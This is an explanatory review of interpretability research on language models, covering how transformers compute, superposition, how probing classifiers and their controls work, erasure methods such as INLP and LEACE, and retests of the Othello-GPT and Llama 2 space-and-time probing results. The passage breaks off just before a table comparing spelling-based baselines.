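# Interpretability of large language models: probing, circuit analysis and their limits in 2025 and 2026

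## What is inside a language model and what researchers try to read from it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its developers choose the architecture, the data and the training procedure. Training then sets the model's parameters, of which a modern system has billions, and nobody decides what any one of them should do. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parameters do after training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work on the mechanisms behind a network's ability to generalise, and most of the methods described below fit that definition.

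Researchers try to interpret a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a given text. Unlike the parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, activations differ from prompt to prompt. Anyone who has the model's parameters can record every activation and overwrite any of them mid-computation, but it is hard to establish what the activations represent.

### One prompt through a transformer

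Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture from 2017. A convenient specimen is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers and is tiny by present standards, but researchers were still publishing experiments on it in 2026. A favourite prompt for it is:

"When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to name the person who receives the drink. An English speaker continues with "Mary", because John is the giver and people do not normally give drinks to themselves. Choosing the most recent name or the most frequent one fails, since both are "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the rule that works, which is to predict the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" switches the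 right answer to "John" and leaves the rest of the sentence the same, which makes the prompt useful for experiments.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokeniser splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The IOI prompt has 14 tokens, one for each word and one for the comma. For each token, the model looks up a learned vector called the embedding (768 numbers in GPT-2 small) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.

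That sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. For one position, layer $\ell$ does this:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, $a_\ell$ is what the layer's attention heads add and $m_\ell$ is what its MLP adds. The final vector is therefore the embedding plus everything the layers added.

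An attention head moves information from earlier positions to later ones. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. A head computes a query vector from the residual stream at the current position, and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. It takes the dot product of the query with each key to get a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. These weights determine how much the head copies from each position. The head then computes a value vector at each position, which contains the information to copy, and averages these vectors using the weights. It multiplies the average by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

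The MLP, or feed-forward layer, processes each position separately. It consists of neurons (3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small). Each neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with its own fixed input vector and applies a nonlinear function to get a single number, the neuron's activation. The activation scales a fixed output vector, and the MLP adds up the scaled vectors from all its neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the input vectors as pattern detectors and the output vectors as the values added when those patterns are detected.

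For the IOI prompt, the model makes its prediction from the residual stream at the last position, the final "to", whose embedding contains nothing about either name. An MLP cannot move information between positions, so at least one attention head must bring in information about Mary.

At the end, the model multiplies the last position's vector by the unembedding matrix. This gives a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For IOI, researchers mostly track the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Wang and colleagues ran 100,000 IOI prompts through GPT-2 small and found a mean logit difference of 3.56. The ratio of two probabilities is $e$ to the power of their logit difference, so a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name outscored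 the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts, though its average probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on its own set of IOI prompts. A model's measured performance on the task therefore depends on the prompts and the scoring rule.

Because the final vector is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logit difference splits into a sum as well:

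$$\text{logit difference} = \sum_c o_c \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})$$

Here $o_c$ is what component $c$ added at the last position, and each $u$ is the unembedding vector of a name. In GPT-2 small, the formula gives one number for each of the 144 heads, one for each of the 12 MLPs and one for the starting embedding. It leaves out some constant terms and layer normalisation, a rescaling step that researchers usually treat as constant for a given prompt. The sum counts only direct contributions, so a head that scores zero may still matter a great deal by changing what later heads attend to.

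Newer models modify the attention heads and MLPs, but all of them keep the residual stream. In Llama 3, several heads share keys and values, and each neuron has an extra gate. DeepSeek-V3 routes tokens among many alternative MLPs.

### Features, neurons and superposition

People can't read meaning directly from a list of 768 numbers, so researchers look for features in it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, define a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input that the model's activations encode. For the token "dog", a feature might be "animal" or "has four legs". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also require a feature to have a causal effect on what the model does. A property can therefore count as a feature under the first definition but not the second,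 so "the model has a feature for X" is a stronger claim in some papers than in others.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a feature is a direction in activation space, given by a fixed vector $\phi$. The dot product $\phi \cdot h$ then measures how strongly the feature is present in an activation $h$, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to the activation should shift the model's behaviour accordingly. In the strong version, every concept works like this, and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions. The weak version covers only some concepts. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version, since simple linear classifiers recover many properties and adding single vectors often shifts behaviour. They also list counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces, and treat linearity as a useful approximation.

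The 768 coordinates of the residual stream have no special standing among its possible directions, because one could rotate them all, rotate the surrounding matrices to compensate, and get the same outputs. Rotating the neurons would change the result, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Single neurons were therefore the natural place to start, and early work on image models found some that responded to one recognisable thing. It also found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads are polysemantic too.

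The leading explanation has been superposition: the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) worked it out in very small networks. Suppose that an activation is a sum of feature directions of length one, each with a strength $\alpha_i$. Reading off feature $j$ gives

$$\phi_j \cdot h = \alpha_j + \sum_{i \neq j} \alpha_i \, (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)$$

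The first term is the signal and the rest is interference. Only 768 directions can be exactly perpendicular in 768 dimensions, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Two directions picked at random have a dot product of around 0.04. If 20 other features are active at strength one, the interference typically comes to about 0.16, which could be tolerable. With 700 active, it would be nearly as large as the signal. Superposition therefore needs sparsity, meaning that any one input activates only a few features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that rare features are therefore the natural candidates for sharing dimensions, whereas frequent ones may need directions with less interference. Neurons would then look polysemantic because many feature directions have a component along each neuron.

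The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition. In the simplest, one feature raises the activation of two neurons, and another raises the first and lowers the second. The two feature directions are perpendicular, there are no more features than dimensions, and the features don't interfere, yet each neuron responds to both. So a polysemantic neuron is weak evidence for superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* presents its occurrence in real networks only as a suspicion. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models, and Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread the classic evidence.

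### Decodable, used, explained

A statement like "the model represents X" can mean at least three different things, and much of the trouble in the field comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that X is decodable, meaning that someone who has the activation can work out X from it. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, might detect from the activation at the final "to" of the IOI prompt that the sentence mentions a store. Even if the probe is correct, this would not show that the store has anything to do with the answer "Mary".

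To show that a model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change something and watch the output. For example, the researcher could run the prompt with the second "John" changed to "Mary", copy one activation from that run into the original run, and see whether the answer shifts towards "John". If it does, that activation carries something the model relies on. A null result is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues warn that if erasing information from an activation leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, this does not prove that the model didn't use it, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

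Explaining X means knowing the algorithm, including what each component does with X and how the steps produce the output. For IOI, Wang and colleagues propose that the model finds all the names, removes any that occur twice and outputs the one that is left, and they name 26 attention heads that they think carry out these steps. A causal effect alone cannot establish an account like this, because different algorithms can give the same answers on every prompt in a test set. On ordinary IOI prompts, for example, the proposed algorithm gives the same answer as a rule that picks the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. The two differ on "John and Mary went to the store. Mary was thirsty, so John gave a drink to", where the subject rule still gives "Mary" but removing every repeated name leaves no name to output.

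The main tools line up with these claims roughly as follows.

| Tool | What the researcher does | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Trains a small classifier to predict a property from activations | Decodable |
| Sparse autoencoder | Trains a second network to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions | Decodable; use needs a separate intervention |
| Reading neurons directly | Describes what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream | Decodable; use needs a separate intervention |
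| Ablation, activation patching, steering | Replaces an activation, copies one in from another run or adds a vector, then measures the output | Used |
| Circuit discovery | Searches for a subset of components that can carry out the task when everything else is ablated | Used, and a starting point for explained |
| Attribution graph | Traces which features influenced which others on the way to one output | A hypothesis about the algorithm, for that output |

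A weaker claim is sometimes enough. Someone who wants to detect deceptive outputs needs a signal that can be decoded reliably, but doesn't need to know the algorithm the model uses. Barez and colleagues make this point in defence of probes, though they advise researchers to treat a probe's result as a hypothesis when they are asking how the model works.

### When a finding survives re-testing

A finding survives a re-test if it still holds after someone changes something that should not affect it. How broadly the researchers worded their claim determines which changes should not matter.

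The least demanding test is to rerun the same experiment on the same model with the same prompts, which catches bugs and chance results. Even without bugs, the results can differ because some tools involve randomness. A sparse autoencoder starts training from random numbers, so a second one trained on identical activations may learn different directions.

The next test is whether a result holds on new prompts for the same task. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Their results are established only for those templates until someone tries other wordings. Barez and colleagues suggest paraphrasing each prompt and measuring whether the same intervention still has the same effect.

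It is not obvious what would count as finding the same mechanism in another model, even a copy of the same architecture trained from a different random seed. The numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 6 in one copy has no reason to match head 6 in another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes that two mechanisms can correspond in function, in position, in when they develop during training, in how they connect to other components, or in the geometry of their weights. Trott compared the timing and position of heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using nine seeds each of four small Pythia models (14 million to 410 million parameters). The timing matched closely, and the heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in every size of model. Their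 position in the network varied much more. A finding that fails this kind of test may still be true of the model in which researchers found it, but it gives little reason to expect the same in a model nobody has examined.

Changing the method can also overturn a result. In ablation, for example, researchers can replace a head's output with zero or with its average over many prompts. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the usual average value. If a head looks important only when its output is set to zero, the damage may come from that unusual value rather than from losing the information the head carries.

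Last, a finding needs a random baseline. Removing any large set of heads is likely to hurt a model, so the drop in performance after removing a circuit means little until someone has also removed random sets of the same size. Barez and colleagues recommend this comparison as standard practice. Similarly, a direction in activation space that supposedly encodes honesty has to outperform random vectors of equal length. Failing this test is worse than failing on another model, because if random components do about as well, the original experiment was no evidence for the claim even in the model where it was run.

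## How a probing classifier works and what its accuracy means

Researchers usually test whether a property can be decoded from a model's activations by training a probe to predict it. Much of what they know about the method's weaknesses comes from studying two language models from 2018, the recurrent network ELMo and the transformer BERT, which was trained to fill in masked words. The lessons also apply to newer models, because a probe receives only vectors and labels, whichever network produced the vectors.

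### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether GPT-2 small distinguishes nouns from verbs. "Love" is a verb in "They love music" and a noun in "Their love ended", so its embedding alone can't settle the matter. The researcher labels the words in a few thousand sentences, runs the model over them with its parameters frozen, and records the residual stream at one layer, at the position of each labelled word. (A property of a whole text, such as its sentiment, has no obvious position, so researchers take the last token or average over all tokens.) Each word now comes with a label and a vector $h$ of 768 numbers. The usual probe is a logistic regression:

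$$p(\text{noun} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts only the weight vector $w$ and the number $b$. The researcher measures accuracy on sentences the probe was not trained on. Accuracy on the training sentences would mean little, since a logistic regression with 768 inputs can fit almost any 769 examples perfectly, whatever their labels. For more than two classes, each class gets its own weight vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers often train one probe per layer. If they report the best layer, they need to choose it using a third set of sentences, because the highest of 12 noisy scores is probably inflated by chance.

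A simpler alternative is to subtract one class average from the other:

$$w = \mu_{\text{noun}} - \mu_{\text{verb}}$$

If noun and verb activations follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best linear direction for separating them is $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{noun}} - \mu_{\text{verb}})$, where $\mu_{\text{noun}}$ and $\mu_{\text{verb}}$ are the class means. The difference of means leaves out $\Sigma$, so it does worse when activations vary strongly along an irrelevant direction that is not orthogonal to it, but it is less prone to overfitting.

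A probe has to be more accurate than always guessing the most common label. In *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), a probe on BERT identified named-entity labels with 93.5% accuracy, but always guessing the most common label would have scored 86.1%. Many papers therefore report the AUC, which is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, however common each class is.

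### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also do well by memorising words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to recognise "walk" from its activation and answer "verb", even if the activation contains nothing about the word's role in the sentence. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control task to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained a second probe of the same design to predict the tags from the same ELMo activations. ELMo cannot have learned the random tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

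Their probes read ELMo's first layer and chose among 45 tags:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe tagged 97.2% of held-out words correctly, and the large MLP 97.3%. With random tags, the linear probe still scored 71.2% and the large MLP 92.8%. The large MLP could have achieved most of its score by memorising a tag for each word, so its accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. ELMo may still encode this information, since the linear probe did about as well on the same activations with much less capacity to memorise. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy and made it far more selective. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise probes, did not reliably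 make them more selective.

Comparing layers by selectivity is riskier. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suspected that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) supports this. Control accuracy fell substantially when the activations came from a randomly initialised network, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. A layer can therefore look selective because its activations make individual words harder to recognise.

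Researchers still use control tasks. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tracked 12 properties through the training of two Pythia models. They trained a control probe alongside every real one and measured decodability by selectivity.

### What an unlimited probe can recover

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the whole idea of penalising powerful probes. They took the aim of probing to be an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation $R$ reduces uncertainty about the tag $T$:

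$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A probe's average loss on new data cannot be lower than the true $H(T \mid R)$, so every probe underestimates the information, and the one with the lowest loss comes closest. On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can train.

A network's activations are a fixed function of the input sentence, so they cannot contain more information about its grammar than the sentence does. They contain just as much if different sentences always produce different activations, which is nearly certain with vectors of real numbers. An ideal probe could then work out the sentence from the activations and parse it from scratch. This would work for almost any network, trained or not, so the probe's success would depend on the structure of English rather than on what the network had learned.

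Pimentel and colleagues instead measured how much BERT adds to a baseline that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. The initial uncertainty about English part-of-speech tags was 3.61 bits, which the baseline reduced to 0.39 and BERT to 0.23. BERT beat the baseline in only five of the eleven languages they tried, although in theory it can't contain less information than the baseline. The shortfall comes from training probes on limited data, and it shows that a probe measures how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues recommended that researchers properly define ease of extraction, but did not attempt to do so.

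*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) offers a definition. Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first small block with a code that treats all $K$ labels as equally likely. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. If the blocks are $B_1, \ldots, B_S$ and the first contains $m$ labels, the total is

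$$L = m \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \; \sum_{k \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j(y_k \mid h_k)}$$

where $q_j(y_k \mid h_k)$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the blocks before $B_j$ gives to the correct label $y_k$. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. The total is therefore low only if the probe predicts well after seeing few examples, which is what one would expect when the activations have a clear structure with respect to the labels.

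Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a larger MLP. On the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). The description length, the number of bits needed to send the tags, was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. On the first layer, it was 515 and 96. Across ten probe designs on the embedding layer, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten. Description length also separated trained from untrained networks better. In another part-of-speech experiment, a probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.8%, and one on a copy with random weights above the embeddings scored 95.7%. The description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

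### When the labels go with something else

Selectivity and description length cannot show which property a probe detects when the label coincides with another property of the text. If every deceptive text in a dataset is long and every honest one short, a probe that detects only length will accurately separate the two, and it will be selective and quick to learn. Barez and colleagues read high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property, but that conclusion is too strong in such cases.

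*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) examines probes trained to detect whether a model saw a text during training. A common test set, WikiMIA, uses older Wikipedia articles as the seen texts and newer ones as the unseen texts. The two groups differ in topic and style, and earlier work had shown that a classifier with no access to the model can tell them apart. One published probe reached an AUC of 0.698 on WikiMIA. It scored 0.540 and 0.519 on models that researchers had trained on benchmark questions, where the seen and unseen questions came from the same source. Those models had seen the questions only once or twice, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it suggests that the date difference accounts for much of the score on WikiMIA.

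Braun's remedy is to require a comparison set that readers cannot distinguish from the suspect texts. He also tried to subtract the effect of surface differences statistically, but the correction was noisier than the test it was meant to fix. One result went from $p = 0.0075$ to $p = 0.0745$ once he included the correction's own uncertainty. This evidence suggests that building matched data is safer than adjusting for unmatched data, though it takes more work.

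The token position at which activations are read can also introduce a confound. Braun reads them before the model sees the answer to a benchmark question, because later activations may reflect how well the model can answer it. A probe on later activations could separate easy questions from hard ones while appearing to detect memorised questions.

### Erasing a property to see whether the model uses it

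Even a well-controlled probe shows only that a property can be decoded from a model's activations. To test whether BERT uses the properties that probes find, Elazar and colleagues removed them and measured how well the model still predicted words, a method they called amnesic probing. They removed each property with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier for the property, projects the activations to remove the directions that classifier uses, and repeats with a new classifier until one does no better than guessing the most common label.

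The removal test has two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions, because any large deletion harms performance. The second gives the model the property's true labels and retrains the output layer, to check whether the missing property explains the drop in performance.

A probe identified with 85.1% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59.3% for guessing. Yet removing that information from BERT's last layer barely changed its accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after. These scores are so high because BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When that word was masked, removing the information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, so BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly in its normal task. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal hurt word prediction, though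 six is very few for a correlation.

The weak point is INLP, which deletes a great deal. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, re-ran the experiment on three of the properties and compared INLP with two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average and the average of the others. The other method comes from *LEACE* (2023), which proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same average activation. With a convex loss, a linear classifier can do no better on a class, on average, than it does on the class's mean, so if the means coincide there is nothing left for it to exploit. LEACE makes them coincide while changing the activations as little as possible:

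$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P \, W (h - \bar{h})$$

$W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the directions that correlate with the property, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Erasing a two-class property removes one direction from the activations.

The table shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each removal and, in brackets, its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. Its accuracy before any removal was 94.1%.

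| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

For the first two properties, INLP made 779 and 765 projections in a model with 768 dimensions, which destroyed nearly everything. Random deletion did even more harm, so INLP gave no evidence that BERT uses either property. The gentler methods removed between 12 and 45 directions and passed the random control each time. The re-test therefore still supported the conclusion that BERT uses part of speech, but the effect was smaller. Removing the fine-grained tags lowered accuracy by 82 percentage points in the original experiment and by 23 to 29 with the gentler methods. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not have the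 data to repeat the phrase-boundary experiment.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) uses separately trained probes to check whether an intervention on BERT fully changes the target property and leaves another unchanged. No method did both well at every layer. In the last layer, INLP, which deletes the distinction between singular and plural, scored 0.33 out of 1 for completeness and 0.78 for leaving the other property unchanged. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers to push an activation from singular to plural, scored 1.00 and 0.72. One likely reason is that no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number, so deleting it produces activations unlike any the model or the checking probes have processed before. Canby and colleagues did not test LEACE, but it may well have the same problem. *LIBERTy* (2026) applies LEACE only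 to medical symptoms, which a patient can lack, and calls erasure ill-defined for concepts like gender or occupation.

LEACE's guarantee is also limited to linear classifiers and to the data used to compute the eraser. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found another gap in image models. They took chest X-ray embeddings and erased the information about whether the patient had a chest tube, which is strongly associated with a collapsed lung. A probe could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The average embeddings of patients with and without a tube can match overall but differ within each diagnosis, and a language model could exploit such differences too.

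Some researchers instead add the probe's direction to the activations and observe how the output changes. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) does this for a probe of answer correctness and compares the effect with that of adding random directions.

### When failing to decode means absence

A failed probe can mean that the information is missing, that it is in a form the probe can't detect, or that the experiment was too small. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) analyzes the last possibility for probes that look for demographic information. On sentence pairs like "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", the AUC was about 1.0 in all the experiments, which covered six models from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. This result shows only that the activations encode the pronoun, and most sentences in ordinary text contain no such demographic marker.

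Suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of sentences carry a marker and that the two groups are far apart in activation space, as they were in every model tested. The AUC compares one sentence from each group. If at least one of the pair has a marker, a good probe almost always ranks them correctly. If neither does, it can only guess. So the best possible score is about

$$\text{AUC}_{\max} \approx 1 - \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

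This is 0.755 when 30% of sentences contain markers and 0.595 when 10% do. A nonlinear probe can't improve on these values, provided the unmarked sentences lie midway between the two groups.

In an audit with 100 held-out sentences, 50 per group, the AUC varies around 0.5 by chance alone with a standard deviation of 0.058, so it must reach about 0.595 to be significant at the 5% level. If 10% of the sentences contain markers, even a perfect probe would miss the information about half the time. An 80% chance of finding it requires roughly 230 sentences. Hai and Li give a shortcut formula for the sample size, but its derivation assumes weakly separated groups. At the smallest separation they measured in a language model, it gives 38 sentences, about a sixth of what their full formula requires. If an audit has too few sentences, they recommend reporting it as "underpowered" instead of calling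 the model "unbiased".

Even with a large enough sample, a probe's failure to find a property doesn't prove that the property is absent from the activations. Pimentel and colleagues argue that almost anything computable from the text is there in some form. A well-powered null result supports only the claim that probes of this kind cannot easily read the property at the layers and positions tested. The result is more convincing if the same probe, on the same amount of data, finds another property that is about as rare and that the model is known to represent.

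### The minimum for a credible probe

A claim that a property is decodable currently needs at least these controls:

- **A strict split.** Sentences made from the same template must not appear in both training and test data. Hai and Li also keep both members of a matched pair on the same side.
- **A text-only baseline.** A classifier that sees the words but not the activations shows how much surface cues can achieve.
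- **A control task and an untrained network.** The real task should beat random labels, and the trained model should beat a randomly initialised one, preferably in description length as well as accuracy.
- **A significance test that retrains the probe.** This means shuffling the labels and fitting a new probe each time. In Braun's simulations, keeping the probe fixed and resampling the test items gave false positives up to 9% of the time, against 2% with retraining. Repeated splits of one dataset don't count as independent experiments either. When Hai and Li treated five of them that way, a test with a nominal 5% error rate gave false alarms in 22% to 37% of cases.

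To claim that the model uses the property, researchers also have to intervene on the model. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026), which studies networks trained on brain recordings, sets out a reasonable rule. The property must be decodable, and erasing it must reduce performance on held-out data by more than erasing random directions does. The drop must also remain statistically significant after correction for the number of properties tested.

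## What probes have found and how it holds up on new data

Few of the best-known probing results on transformers came with all of these controls. Researchers have since retested several of these results with stricter baselines and new data. Some have held up well, while simple cues in the input explain others almost entirely.

### The board state in Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the names of the squares played, such as "F4", with no description of the board or rules. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases. Memorised games can't explain this, because a copy trained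 without any game that opened with C5 had an error rate of 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. A small MLP probe misclassified only 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on the untrained network. To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe classified one square differently. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the adjustment to 0.12 with it.

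The linear probes had failed because of the choice of labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the perspective of the player whose turn it was. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, against 75.0% with black and white. Suppose that $s$ is $+1$ for my disc and $-1$ for yours, and that $t$ is $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. The disc's colour is then the product $s \cdot t$, which an MLP can compute from $s$ and $t$ but a linear probe can't. Adding the probe's direction to the residual stream changed the model's moves as effectively as the earlier method, with an average of 0.10 errors.

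The linear result has replicated. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that the same kind of probe works on variants with different rules, though less well on models trained on several games at once. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the experiments to larger architectures, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and supports the original claim. A more worrying replication is *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), in which a linear probe succeeded even on a one-layer model. Perhaps much of the board can be guessed from the moves with little computation.

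Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how easy. A classifier that knew who had played on each square and how long ago, but never worked out any flips, got 80% of the squares right. Garg calls this score the floor and reports how much of the remaining gap a probe closes:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The ceiling is 100%, since the moves fully determine the board. The linear black-and-white probe scored 74%, below the floor of 81%, so it gives no evidence of anything beyond disc placement. The linear "mine" and "yours" probe scored 99%, closing 92% of the gap between floor and ceiling. Garg's nonlinear black-and-white probe closed only 45%, but it was trained on few examples and reached just 89% accuracy. At the 98.3% accuracy that Li and colleagues obtained, it would have closed about 90%. The claim that Othello-GPT keeps track of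 the board, including flips, has therefore held up under a demanding test.

### What the board is good for

It is less clear how much the model relies on its board representation. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the probe read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest at which the model's top predictions were all legal moves. From about move 30, the predictions were often legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probe read the full board. Most empty squares are legal late in the game, so simpler rules may be enough to predict legal moves. Altering the board representation still changed the predicted moves in late positions, which suggests that the model uses both the board and simpler rules.

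*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found a weak link between a board probe and the predictions of other game-playing models. In the representation that feeds the output, the directions that most affected the probe were almost perpendicular to those that most affected the next move. Training a model jointly with a board probe barely reduced its illegal moves. This experiment examined only the end of the computation, where a model may already have computed its moves and no longer be using the board state, so it doesn't contradict the Othello interventions, which changed earlier layers too.

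The form of the representation also depends on the task. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studied a task whose rules constrain groups of cells. The model represented the state of each group rather than of each cell, and activation patching confirmed that it used these representations. Probing only for single cells could have missed this.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model falls back on the board when it learns something new. They call their test an inductive bias probe, although it doesn't train a classifier on activations. It works as follows:

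1. Assign each board position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the model on a small set of games with these labels.
3. Check its answers on other games, and repeat with new random labels.

A model should give the same answer for Othello games that reach the same board by different moves, and often give different answers for games that reach different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on the first test and 0.62 on the second, while a transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained model was especially likely to confuse different boards that allowed the same legal moves.

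Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly. After they fine-tuned it to predict gravitational forces, its predictions implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems. They also cite earlier work that found a "bag of heuristics" inside Othello-GPT, meaning many separate rules rather than one coherent procedure.

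Models that did better on the random-label test were also better at learning natural questions, such as whether black has more discs than white. This helps answer the objection that the test is unfair because random labels aren't a linear function of the squares, so even a model with a perfect linear representation of the board might struggle to learn them from a few examples. A model can evidently encode the board and use it to choose moves without drawing on it for other tasks.

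### Maps and dates in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from the Llama 2 models. They ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through each model, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name, and fitted a linear regression to predict latitude and longitude from it. They used the same method to predict the locations of places in the United States and New York City, and the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones.

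The spelling of a name often reveals a language or a region, so Garg predicted the same coordinates and dates from short letter sequences in the names. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variance that each method explains, for the 70-billion-parameter model. The last column assumes a ceiling of 1.

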